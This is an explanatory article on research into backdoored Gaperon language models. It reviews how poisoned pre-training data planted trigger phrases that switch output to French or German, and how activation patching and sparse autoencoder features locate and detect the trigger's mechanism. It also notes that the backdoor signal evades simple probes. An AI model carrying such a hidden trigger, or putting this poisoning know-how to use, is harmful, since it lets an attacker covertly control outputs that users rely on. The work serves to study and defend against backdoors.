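# Locating a backdoor's mechanism with sparse autoencoders: features that detect the trigger and features that control the behaviour

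## Backdoors, transformer components and sparse autoencoder features

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted by training or editing the model, and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare phrase or a tag. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker wanted when a certain phrase appears. The post also mentions experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived a range of safety training methods.

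*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned training examples is enough to plant a backdoor, even as models grow. It adds that the security community has not agreed on a defence that is practical at scale.

An auditor examining a suspect model wants to know whether it has a backdoor and what triggers it, so they look for an internal signal that is strong on the trigger and absent elsewhere. An editor wants to remove the behaviour, so they need a part of the model's internal state that changes the output when it is changed. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, found that a single signal often doesn't serve both purposes. In their models, many of the cleanest signals of the trigger had almost no effect on the behaviour.

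An editor trying to remove a backdoor also has a reason to change as little of the model as possible. In a related study of one of the same models, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) stopped a backdoor completely by corrupting the model's state at a single position in the text, but this also damaged the model's ordinary abilities. Sparse autoencoders can split that state into features, which editors hope to remove individually without affecting the rest. How much a feature can affect the model's behaviour depends partly on where in the model it comes from.

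### What each layer adds

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, which depends only on the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice. First the attention block collects information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result. Then the MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, reads the new total and adds a vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the framework in which most work of this kind describes a transformer. If r is the residual stream as it enters a layer, a the attention block's contribution and m the MLP's, then

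r after attention = r + a

r after the layer = r + a + m

A block can remove an earlier contribution only by adding that contribution's negative, because blocks don't overwrite what came before.

The 8-billion-parameter model in the Inria studies has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Antoun and colleagues count layers from zero, so the residual stream after layer 15 is the sum of 33 vectors: one embedding, 16 attention contributions and 16 MLP contributions. The MLP output of layer 15 is one of the 33. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at the final position determine the next token. Only that position has access to the whole input, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

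Antoun and colleagues read the model's activations at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both are added. An attention block has several heads working in parallel (32 in this model, each producing 128 numbers). A matrix called the output projection converts their joined outputs into the vector a, which is added to the residual stream. For the attention site, Antoun and colleagues take the joined outputs before this conversion. The difference is small here because either vector reflects one layer's contribution.

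However, an edit to one component's output can miss much of a signal that an edit to the residual stream would reach. Suppose the attention blocks of layers 4, 5 and 6 each add part of a trigger signal. Deleting the signal from layer 5's attention output leaves the parts from layers 4 and 6 in the stream, where later layers can still use them. An edit to the residual stream after layer 6 reaches all three parts. Antoun and colleagues expected the residual stream to be the best place to intervene for a similar reason. Earlier circuit work on the same models had traced the trigger's effect from early attention heads, through the residual stream, to the last MLP.

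### What a feature is

The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, because one number commonly takes part in several unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that re-describes the vector in more readable terms. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the language model, whose own weights stay as they were. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

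h = f(x)

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_M d_M

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero, leaving a list h of M non-negative numbers. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector as x̂ by adding a constant b, the decoder bias, to a sum of fixed vectors d₁ to d_M weighted by the entries of h. Each feature is one entry in this dictionary of vectors. Its activation h_j is how strongly it fires on the current input, and its decoder direction d_j is the vector it adds to x̂, multiplied by h_j.

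A toy case has vectors of only two numbers and a dictionary of three features:

| | Decoder direction | Raw encoder score | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| Feature 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |

Let the original vector be x = (1.3, 2.1) and the decoder bias b = (0.1, −0.1). The encoder ignores scores below 0.1, so feature 1 stays off. Adding up gives

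x̂ = (0.1, −0.1) + (0, 0.5) + (1.2, 1.6) = (1.3, 2.0)

The second number in the rebuilt vector x̂ is 0.1 lower than in the original x. If x̂ replaces x in the model, that difference is lost.

Suppose that feature 3 is the one that fires on the trigger. The auditor monitors its activation, which is 2.0. The editor subtracts its contribution, (1.2, 1.6), from the sum, which leaves (0.1, 0.5 − 0.1) = (0.1, 0.4), and runs the rest of the model to see whether the behaviour stops. This run is necessary because the SAE's arithmetic doesn't show whether removing the feature will stop the behaviour. Training pushes an SAE to rebuild x accurately from few features, and a direction can help rebuild x even if no later layer uses it.

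Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, greater accuracy usually requires giving up some sparsity. Antoun and colleagues chose very sparse SAEs. For the 8B model, they trained dictionaries of roughly 32,000 and 131,000 features, about 8 and 32 times the length of the vectors. In their main architecture, they aimed for an average of one or five active features per token, so each active feature has to account for a large share of the vector. The headline results of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, come from SAEs with 40 active features per token.

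The main architecture is the JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. It gives each feature its own threshold. Encoder scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. The cut-off of 0.1 in the toy case works this way, whereas a plain ReLU would have let the 0.05 through. The training loss penalises the number of active features instead of the total size of their activations, so it avoids shrinking the strong ones.

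For comparison, Antoun and colleagues also trained Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues developed. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains them together. In the Inria runs, the first quarter of the features, the first half and the full set each had to reconstruct the vector on their own. BatchTopK keeps the B × K largest activations across a batch of B vectors and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection.

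The nesting is meant to reduce a known defect. In an ordinary SAE with a large dictionary, a general feature can fail to fire on cases that narrower features cover. Bussmann and colleagues show a feature for female words that fires on "she", "girl" and "Sue"; in a larger dictionary, its counterpart no longer fires on "Lily", because a feature for that name has absorbed the case. Something similar could mislead a search for a backdoor, since a general feature for French output might not fire on triggered prompts if a narrower feature had absorbed them. Matryoshka training reduces this absorption, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. A feature's number therefore identifies it only within one trained SAE, and a second SAE trained on the same model may learn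 different features.

### The Gaperon models and their triggers

Testing whether a feature controls a backdoor requires a model whose trigger is already known. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of such models, with their data and training code. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters; the later Inria papers call the smallest "1B". All three are general English-French models, trained on text that is 54 to 65 per cent English and 24 to 39 per cent French, with computer code making up most of the rest.

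Into this text the developers mixed two backdoors, using data from the UK's AI Security Institute. The phrase *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat* switches English text to French, and *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum* switches it to German. Each poisoned example was a natural English passage, then the trigger, then a continuation in the target language. There were 25,600 examples for each trigger, scattered through a training run of two to four trillion tokens, and the model met each example once. Godey and colleagues then tried the triggers on 1,000 documents from a newer web collection that did not overlap with the training data:

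| Model | Layers | Length of residual stream | Training tokens | Switch to French | Switch to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B ("1B") | 16 | 2,048 | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 5,120 | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The German column is surprising because the German trigger works almost as reliably as the French one, even though German makes up, according to Antoun and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of the training data. The German backdoor has still been harder to study: Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results with its trigger, attributed them to the scarcity of German in training, and confined their circuit analysis to French.

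In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out another advantage of Gaperon as a test bed. Most earlier research added backdoors by fine-tuning (further training a finished model). Gaperon's triggers were in its pre-training data, as they would be if an attacker had slipped poisoned pages into a web crawl. Lasnier and colleagues also criticise an earlier study for comparing a clean model with a poisoned one, since the two may differ in ways unrelated to the trigger. With Gaperon, researchers can use the same model throughout and change only the input.

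There are few alternatives to the Gaperon models. Apertus, another openly released model family, has a planted trigger for German responses, but its developers planted it using only 50 conversations, each repeated twice. Antoun and colleagues could not get this trigger to work reliably in preliminary tests, and they suspect there were too few examples. Their feature-level results cover only the 1B and 8B Gaperon models because SAE training on the 24B model did not reliably converge.

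The switch of language is a harmless stand-in for a harmful payload such as insecure code or abusive text. Kulumba and colleagues give two practical reasons for the substitution. First, training a model to do harm when triggered can also degrade its behaviour on other inputs, and it is a poor use of computing time on a model meant for public release. Second, harm is hard to score, whereas language is easy to identify. A standard classifier can label a continuation as French or English, and the gap between the model's scores for common French and English tokens gives a continuous measure before the model generates any text.

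Lasnier and colleagues' third argument, which matters more than the first two, is that a model with this kind of backdoor has to recognise the trigger, carry a signal forward through its layers and redirect its output at the end, whatever the payload. Studying a language switch should therefore reveal mechanisms that other backdoors share. This is plausible for the three broad steps but much weaker for the particular layers and features involved, because Gaperon routinely writes French, while a dangerous payload may be a behaviour that safety training normally suppresses. They leave open whether harmful backdoors would reuse a model's existing circuits, as the language-switching backdoors appear to, or need their own.

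## Locating the trigger signal with activation patching

An SAE covers one activation site, so a researcher has to choose a site before looking for features. The 8B Gaperon model has 96 sites (three in each of 32 layers), each with a separate vector for every token in the prompt. The Inria group narrowed the search with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how much the output changes.

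### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with a factual question. The clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted prompt. They then repeat the corrupted run but replace one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

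For a backdoor, the "clean" run is, confusingly, the one in which the trigger works. Kulumba and colleagues used English passages followed by the French trigger as their clean prompts. For the corrupted run they kept the passage but replaced the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve), and the model went back to English. They scored each run by its logit difference at the final position:

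LD = average logit of a set of French tokens − average logit of a set of English tokens

A positive LD means that the model leans towards French. Recovery then places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

Recovery (%) = 100 × (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 after the noise, a gap of 6.4. Suppose restoring one MLP's output raises the corrupted run's LD from −0.9 to 3.1. The recovery is 100 × (3.1 + 0.9) / 6.4, or 62.5 per cent. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the LD, and 100 means it restored the full preference for French.

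A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting one corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour stops. Kulumba and colleagues report the effect as mitigation, which is 100 per cent minus the recovery. If the LD falls from 5.5 to −0.9, mitigation is 100 per cent. If it falls to −1.3, mitigation is about 106 per cent, because the patched run leans further towards English than the fully corrupted one.

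*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the model switches to French only if components A and B both respond to their part of the trigger. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone stops the switch. If instead either component is enough, restoring A brings the switch back, but corrupting A does nothing because B still causes the switch. A nine-token trigger probably requires the model to combine many partial signals, so restoring one component at a time will tend to understate what each contributes.

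Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference can rise merely because a patch damages the model. Damage tends to pull the model's logits closer together, so a logit difference that favoured English moves back towards zero. With the medians above, a patch that only removed the preference for English would score 100 × 0.9 / 6.4, or 14 per cent recovery, so small positive scores need support from a second kind of evidence.

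### Where the trigger signal forms

To separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of any odd Latin phrase, Lasnier and colleagues invented ten fake triggers for each language and used them in the corrupted runs. Each fake trigger matched the real one in total length and in the number of tokens per word. Patching from a real-trigger run into a fake-trigger run therefore transfers only what distinguishes the real phrase.

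They took 1,000 English passages that postdate the models' training data, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and translated the pieces with another language model. Their score was the change in the log probability of the first token y of the translated continuation:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the patch) − log p(y | fake trigger)

When the researchers patched one layer and one trigger token at a time, they saw a signal form at the trigger's final token between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network. It formed at 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of depth in the 8B model, or around layers 2 to 4, and within the first four to seven of 40 layers in the 24B model. Models may therefore recognise the trigger in their earliest layers, however deep they are.

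The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception to this pattern. Its signal first appeared at a token in the middle of the phrase and moved to the final token only around layer 12 of 16. An SAE that covers the final token in an earlier layer could miss much of this signal.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues then asked whether the backdoor has its own mechanism. They patched one attention head at a time, using the head's average activation over all real-trigger prompts so that the content of individual passages would average out. They called the ten heads with the largest effects "trigger heads". To find "language heads", they used prompts without triggers and patched from runs with, for example, a French context into runs with an English context, while keeping the continuation in French.

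They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. For two sets of ten that share x heads,

J = x / (20 − x)

Across the three model sizes, the index ran from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8B model, the French trigger shared five heads with ordinary French and the German trigger shared six with ordinary German. Two random sets of ten heads would have an expected index below 0.01 and a less than one-in-a-million chance of sharing five heads. The models also relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the poisoned data is unlikely to have created these heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack components the model already uses to set its output language.

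That conclusion holds best for the end of the process. In the 8B model, the French overlap is clearest at one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30, long after the trigger signal has formed, so it is weak evidence about how the model recognises the phrase. Even in these late layers, the match is only partial. The layer-27 head's average output under the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output in French text, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one.

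Lasnier and colleagues also disabled the overlapping heads and compared the effect on perplexity with that of disabling random heads. Perplexity rises as the model gets worse at predicting the continuation. It rose for German at every model size but barely moved for French in the 8B and 24B models. They attribute this to the large share of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce French. If so, this is the case Heimersheim and Nanda describe in which either of two components is enough. The shared heads carry information about French, but this test does not show that the French backdoor needs them.

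### How the signal reaches the last trigger position

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail, mostly using 100 prompts with five random corruptions of each. They divided its path into three stages: attention heads gather the trigger into one position, the signal persists there through the middle layers, and the last MLP converts it into French output.

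In the embeddings, the trigger is spread over nine token positions. Restoring the activations at all nine gave about 100 per cent recovery from layer 0 onwards. Restoring only the last trigger position did almost nothing at layer 0, but recovery rose over later layers along an S-shaped curve, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Attention must have moved the trigger information to that position, since only attention can move information between positions. Kulumba and colleagues place this gathering stage in layers 3 to 7.

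No single head accounts for most of the effect. The output projection sums a separate contribution from each head, so they could restore the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. The best head recovered 2 to 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together recovered about 20 to 25 per cent. When they shuffled the nine trigger tokens and repeated the test, every head scored close to zero.

The trigger usually still works when its words are reordered, but rarely when its tokens are shuffled. With the tokens in random order, only 12 per cent of prompts favoured French, against 98 per cent with the real trigger. When whole words were reordered, four of the five alternative orders still worked at least 96 per cent of the time, while complete reversal worked 69.8 per cent of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three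 words' contributions together. Because addition doesn't depend on order, this would explain why most reorderings work, but not why complete reversal works less well. They suggest that reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't adapted to.

Other backdoors may depend on fewer heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head's selective attention in certain critical layers lowered attack success by 38.2 to 60.2 per cent, depending on the trigger. These figures are not directly comparable with Gaperon's 3 per cent, because Kulumba and colleagues restored heads, while the *Backdoor Collapse* experiment disabled them. If a trigger needs several heads at once, restoring one alone will have little effect even though disabling it has a large one.

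### Noise or ordinary words

The choice of corruption also affects the result, most strongly at the gathering stage. Zhang and Nanda had already found that Gaussian noise can disturb more than the information under study, because it produces embeddings that did not occur in training. They tested GPT-2, a small model, on choosing the correct one of two names. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, an early attention head that previous work had found helpful appeared to hurt performance. The effect disappeared when they swapped in a different name instead, and they recommend replacing tokens with similar ones wherever possible.

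Kulumba and colleagues saw the same kind of damage in Gaperon. In six of ten test cases, the noise made the model output repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of the expected English. They therefore reran the main measurements on 30 prompts with "neutral-word" corruption, which replaces the trigger's embeddings with those of common English words such as "the" and "of".

| | Gaussian noise | Neutral words |
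|---|---|---|
| Median LD of the corrupted run | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Gap to the clean run's median of 5.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Recovery from restoring the last trigger position at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Mitigation from corrupting the last trigger position | above 100% | about 95% |

The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points for restoration at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the layer-31 MLP. The disagreement at layer 3 is far too large to come from the different gaps. Kulumba and colleagues attribute it to heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to draw on the other trigger positions. In their account, noise at those positions gives the heads such abnormal input that the restored signal can't get through, while neutral words leave the heads working.

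They introduced the check because they were concerned that noise artificially widens the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but their medians show a wider gap with neutral words. They also maintain that the curve's midpoint at layers 4 and 5 does not depend on the corruption. That is hard to reconcile with the 47 per cent recovery at layer 3, which suggests that nearly half the signal is already in place by then. Lasnier and colleagues, whose fake triggers are also made of normal tokens, found the signal forming around layers 2 to 4. The noise probably makes the gathering stage look later than it is.

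### The middle layers

From about layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last trigger position, but patching reveals few components that build on it. When Kulumba and colleagues restored MLP outputs one at a time in layers 5 to 30, recovery was consistently negative, between −5 and −20 per cent. Read literally, this would mean these MLPs push the model away from French.

Kulumba and colleagues call the negative scores an artefact of adding an MLP output from a triggered run to a residual stream from a corrupted run, where it doesn't fit. This is plausible, especially given the false negative that Zhang and Nanda found under noise. However, some components do work against the behaviour under study, including two well-known heads in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. The neutral-word rerun could have helped to settle the matter, but it covered only the MLP in layer 31. The negative scores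 do rule out a large positive contribution from any one of these MLPs on its own.

To see how the trigger signal is represented as it passes through the layers, Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the residual stream at a given layer whether the text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and about 1 at the last layer. Shallow nonlinear classifiers also failed to detect the signal. Yet corrupting the last trigger position in these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been there.

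A defender who scans the middle of the network for signs of French would therefore miss this backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues also describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, which separates French from English, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They estimated the French direction at each layer by subtracting the English vector from the French one for each of 30 sentence pairs and averaging the differences. These differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they varied so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They rely on the patching experiments instead.

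The probes have a similar weakness. With 60 sentences and vectors of 4,096 numbers, many classifiers could separate the two languages perfectly, and training picks out one of them. A probe's failure on triggered prompts therefore shows only that the signal is missing from the pattern this probe learned. The signal could still be related to French in some other way, and a classifier trained on triggered prompts might detect it.

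### The last layer and the puzzle of layer 17

The late change in the probes' predictions is consistent with the patching results at the output. Restoring the layer-31 MLP alone recovered 62 per cent of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. This was the largest contribution of any component, about three times the next largest, and it barely changed with neutral words. The result broadly agrees with *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which identified MLPs as the most important part of the mechanism.

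The attention block in layer 17 contributed the next most, at 22 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its role is unclear. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger tokens layer by layer, layers 0 and 17 stood out as critical. Lasnier and colleagues had also found a layer-17 head that was active for both the French and the German trigger. But zeroing the block's whole output did not reduce the switch enough to confirm that the backdoor depends on it. Kulumba and colleagues suspect that the block matters for only some prompts.

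The two studies' results also differ in the late layers. Lasnier and colleagues found shared French heads in layers 27 and 30, while the attention block that stood out for Kulumba and colleagues was layer 17. Differences in method could explain this. Lasnier and colleagues patched in averaged activations and scored one correct next token, whereas Kulumba and colleagues patched prompt by prompt and scored whole sets of French and English tokens. Neither group tested which difference matters.

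### The single-position bottleneck

Kulumba and colleagues describe the whole path as a serial bottleneck at the last trigger position. Replacing the residual stream there with its corrupted version, at any single layer, completely removed the preference for French when the corruption was Gaussian noise. When the corruption used neutral words, which they tried at layers 5, 15 and 31, it removed about 95 per cent. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onwards had almost no effect, even when they corrupted all eight together. Corrupting the last position as well raised mitigation to about 108 per cent.

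Part of this follows from the experiment's design, because the trigger comes at the end of every prompt and its last position is therefore also where the model predicts the next token. After layer 31, the vector at that position necessarily determines the output. At layer 0, corrupting it destroys one of the trigger's tokens, so the trigger predictably fails. The results between these layers are more informative. Most of the signal has reached this position by about layer 7, and after corruption at layer 15 the model can't rebuild much of it from the other eight positions, even though 16 layers of attention remain. The signal from a trigger in the middle of a longer prompt might take a different route, since it would have to travel on to later positions.

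Corrupting the bottleneck is a poor repair because the vector at that position also holds what the model has gathered about the passage's subject, grammar and plausible continuations. Replacing the vector discards this information along with the trigger signal. Kulumba and colleagues found that the model could produce nonsense after corruption by any of the methods they used, although they did not measure the damage systematically. Removing the layer-31 MLP would carry a similar risk, because it handles the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way.

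Antoun and colleagues used the bottleneck to decide where to look for features. They reasoned that any feature able to control the switch must be visible at the last trigger position, either while the signal persists there or as the model turns it into output, so they measured the features' response to the trigger at that position. Both circuit studies support this choice for the French trigger in the 8B model. For the German trigger, the only support is Lasnier and colleagues' layer-by-layer patching, which found the signal at the final token early in the 8B model but only around layer 12 in the 1B model.

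## Finding features that detect the trigger

Each SAE for the 8B model has tens of thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues ranked the features by where they fire. A good detector fires at the last trigger position and almost nowhere else, so a high rank is more convincing when the comparison includes a wider range of other text.

### The three-way contrast

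For each target language, Antoun and colleagues compared three sets of text:

| Set | Contents | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | English prompts from outside the models' pre-training data, with the trigger at the end | 5,000 prompts | Positive examples, read only at the last trigger position |
| Translation prompts | Ordinary requests to translate English text into the target language | 10,000 prompts | Negative examples |
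| Pre-training documents | Random samples from one of Gaperon's training mixtures, minus any that contain a trigger | 100,000 documents, about 100 million tokens | Negative examples |

The pre-training documents contain English, French, code and other text in the same proportions as the original mixture. Checking features against these documents rules out those that respond to something common. For example, a feature for French words fires at millions of positions in them, so it is clearly not a trigger detector.

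The documents are a weaker check on features that respond to a change of language, because few ordinary documents switch from English to French. A feature that represents "the text so far is English, but French comes next" would fire at the last trigger position and rarely in the documents, even though it is unrelated to the Latin phrase. A translation request also has the model switch from English to French, but without the trigger. If the feature fires there too, it probably represents French output, translation or instructions in general.

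The text in these requests comes from FineTranslations, a dataset that Hugging Face built by machine-translating web pages from more than 500 languages into English, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). The use of translated English probably matters little, since the pre-training documents contain plenty of ordinary English.

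A more serious gap is that neither control set was built to include near misses, such as the invented Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues compared with the real triggers, or the shuffled trigger tokens that Kulumba and colleagues used. Without near misses, a feature that fires on any strange Latin phrase after English text could still get a perfect score. One attention feature does score 1.0 for both the French and the German trigger, which is possible because neither trigger appears among the other's negative examples.

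Reordered triggers would be a useful test too. Most reorderings of the three words still switch the model to French, so a feature that detects what actually activates the backdoor should keep firing on those, while a feature that recognises only the exact phrase would not.

### Precision, recall and F1

Antoun and colleagues count a feature as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Let TP (true positives) be the number of triggered prompts on which it fires, FN (false negatives) the number on which it stays silent, and FP (false positives) the number of times it fires on the negatives. Then

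Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that occur on the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. If triggers are rare, a feature that fires on everything has perfect recall but an F1 near zero.

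In the main set of layer-15 SAEs, the best detector in every run has a recall of at least 0.968, so these detectors differ almost entirely in precision. High recall is expected because every positive example ends with the same nine tokens, and a feature that responds to one example will probably respond to the others.

Consider attention feature 11435, the best French detector in one of these SAEs. Its precision is 0.213, its recall 0.994 and its F1 only 0.351. With 5,000 triggered prompts,

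TP = 0.994 × 5,000 = 4,970

TP + FP = 4,970 / 0.213 ≈ 23,330

FP ≈ 23,330 − 4,970 ≈ 18,400

If the negatives are individual tokens, that is about 18,400 false alarms in 100 million, or 2 in every 10,000. The same calculation for other French detectors at layer 15 gives:

| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false alarms per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 11435 | 0.213 | 0.994 | 0.351 | 18,400 |
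| Residual stream 16568 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 0.655 | 5,300 |
| Attention 48600 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 60 |
| Residual stream 11807 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 10 |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Antoun and colleagues published; they do not report these figures themselves. The calculation ignores the tokens in the translation prompts, which would add at most about 10 per cent to the total. It also assumes that the negatives were counted per token. They describe the negatives as "token activations", but they ran the analysis with a setting that reads only the last token, and they explain that setting only for the triggered prompts. If it also applied to the negatives, there would be only 110,000 of them, and feature 11435 would fire on one in six.

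On the per-token reading, a feature with a poor F1 can still be very selective. The score is low because the negatives outnumber the positives by 20,000 to one. With 5,000 negative tokens instead of 100 million, the same feature should produce about one false positive, and its F1 would be close to 1. F1 scores from studies with different proportions of triggered text are therefore not comparable.

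Whether 2 false alarms in 10,000 tokens are tolerable depends on how an auditor uses the feature. The documents average about 1,000 tokens. If no document had more than one false alarm, feature 11435 would flag about 18 per cent of harmless documents, and feature 11807 about one in 10,000.

Combining the two control sets also weakens the translation check. Suppose a feature fires on every triggered prompt and once on every translation prompt, just before the translation begins, but nowhere else. With 10,000 false alarms, a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5, it would rank above feature 11435 despite responding to any switch into French. Residual-stream feature 16568, with about 5,300 implied false alarms, could be such a feature, or it could fire on scattered web text. Separate false-alarm rates for the two control sets would distinguish these cases.

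### More triggers in the SAE's training data

A detector can exist only if the SAE has learned a feature for the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 4 billion tokens from the Gaperon mixture, in which about 0.02 per cent of the data are triggered examples. They also trained SAEs on a trigger-enriched mixture, in which the share was about 1 per cent. Both conditions used the same language model, so any difference comes from the SAE.

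Each cell in the table below summarises twelve SAEs, covering three activation sites, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. Each SAE contributes the F1 score of its best feature.

| Target and layer | Architecture | Best F1, ordinary → enriched | Median F1, ordinary → enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 15 | JumpReLU | 0.946 → 1.000 | 0.324 → 1.000 |
| French, 15 | Matryoshka | 0.810 → 1.000 | 0.348 → 0.988 |
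| French, 26 | JumpReLU | 0.296 → 0.868 | 0.130 → 0.129 |
| French, 26 | Matryoshka | 0.131 → 0.959 | 0.064 → 0.057 |
| German, 15 | JumpReLU | 0.946 → 1.000 | 0.700 → 1.000 |
| German, 15 | Matryoshka | 0.957 → 1.000 | 0.619 → 0.994 |
| German, 26 | JumpReLU | 0.266 → 0.743 | 0.097 → 0.106 |
| German, 26 | Matryoshka | 0.137 → 0.957 | 0.088 → 0.084 |

At layer 15, near-perfect detection was the exception before enrichment and became usual after it. With enriched data, JumpReLU SAEs at all three activation sites reached an F1 of 1.0 for both triggers. At layer 26, enrichment raised the best scores steeply, from 0.296 to 0.868 for French, but the medians hardly moved, and a typical SAE still had no good detector.

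When a reported score is the best of many, it may partly reflect chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests an untrained SAE on activations from image models. The SAE's best F1 for matching a feature to a labelled concept rose steadily with dictionary size, because a larger pool of random features contains more accidental matches. Chance can't explain a feature that detects all 5,000 triggered prompts with at most two or three false positives in 100 million tokens, but it could explain part of the difference between two weak scores, such as 0.131 and 0.296.

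Other research suggests that an SAE's training data determines which features it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report on a small chat model, studies the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An SAE trained on web text needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from an SAE trained on chats. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), SAEs fine-tuned on selected physics text had features for more of the field's rare terms.

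The likely reason is that an SAE has a limited dictionary, and a feature for a rare pattern does little to reduce its average error. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found that a concept tends to get its own feature once its frequency approaches one divided by the number of features in use. For the two dictionary sizes here, that would be about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 131,000 tokens. If each triggered example is 1,024 tokens long and contains one trigger, the trigger's last token makes up about 1 in 100,000 tokens in the enriched data. The larger dictionary should then be near the threshold for learning a trigger feature, and the smaller one well short of it.

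The attention SAEs at layer 15 fit this prediction. With enriched data, the two smaller dictionaries reached only 0.351 and 0.368 for French, while the two larger ones reached 0.994 and 1.000. The MLP and residual-stream SAEs don't fit, because even their smaller dictionaries scored 0.999 or higher. The rule also doesn't explain how an SAE trained on the ordinary mixture, where the trigger is fifty times rarer, reached 0.946. Frequency is probably only part of the explanation. If the trigger changes the activations sharply at some sites, a feature for it would reduce the SAE's training loss more there.

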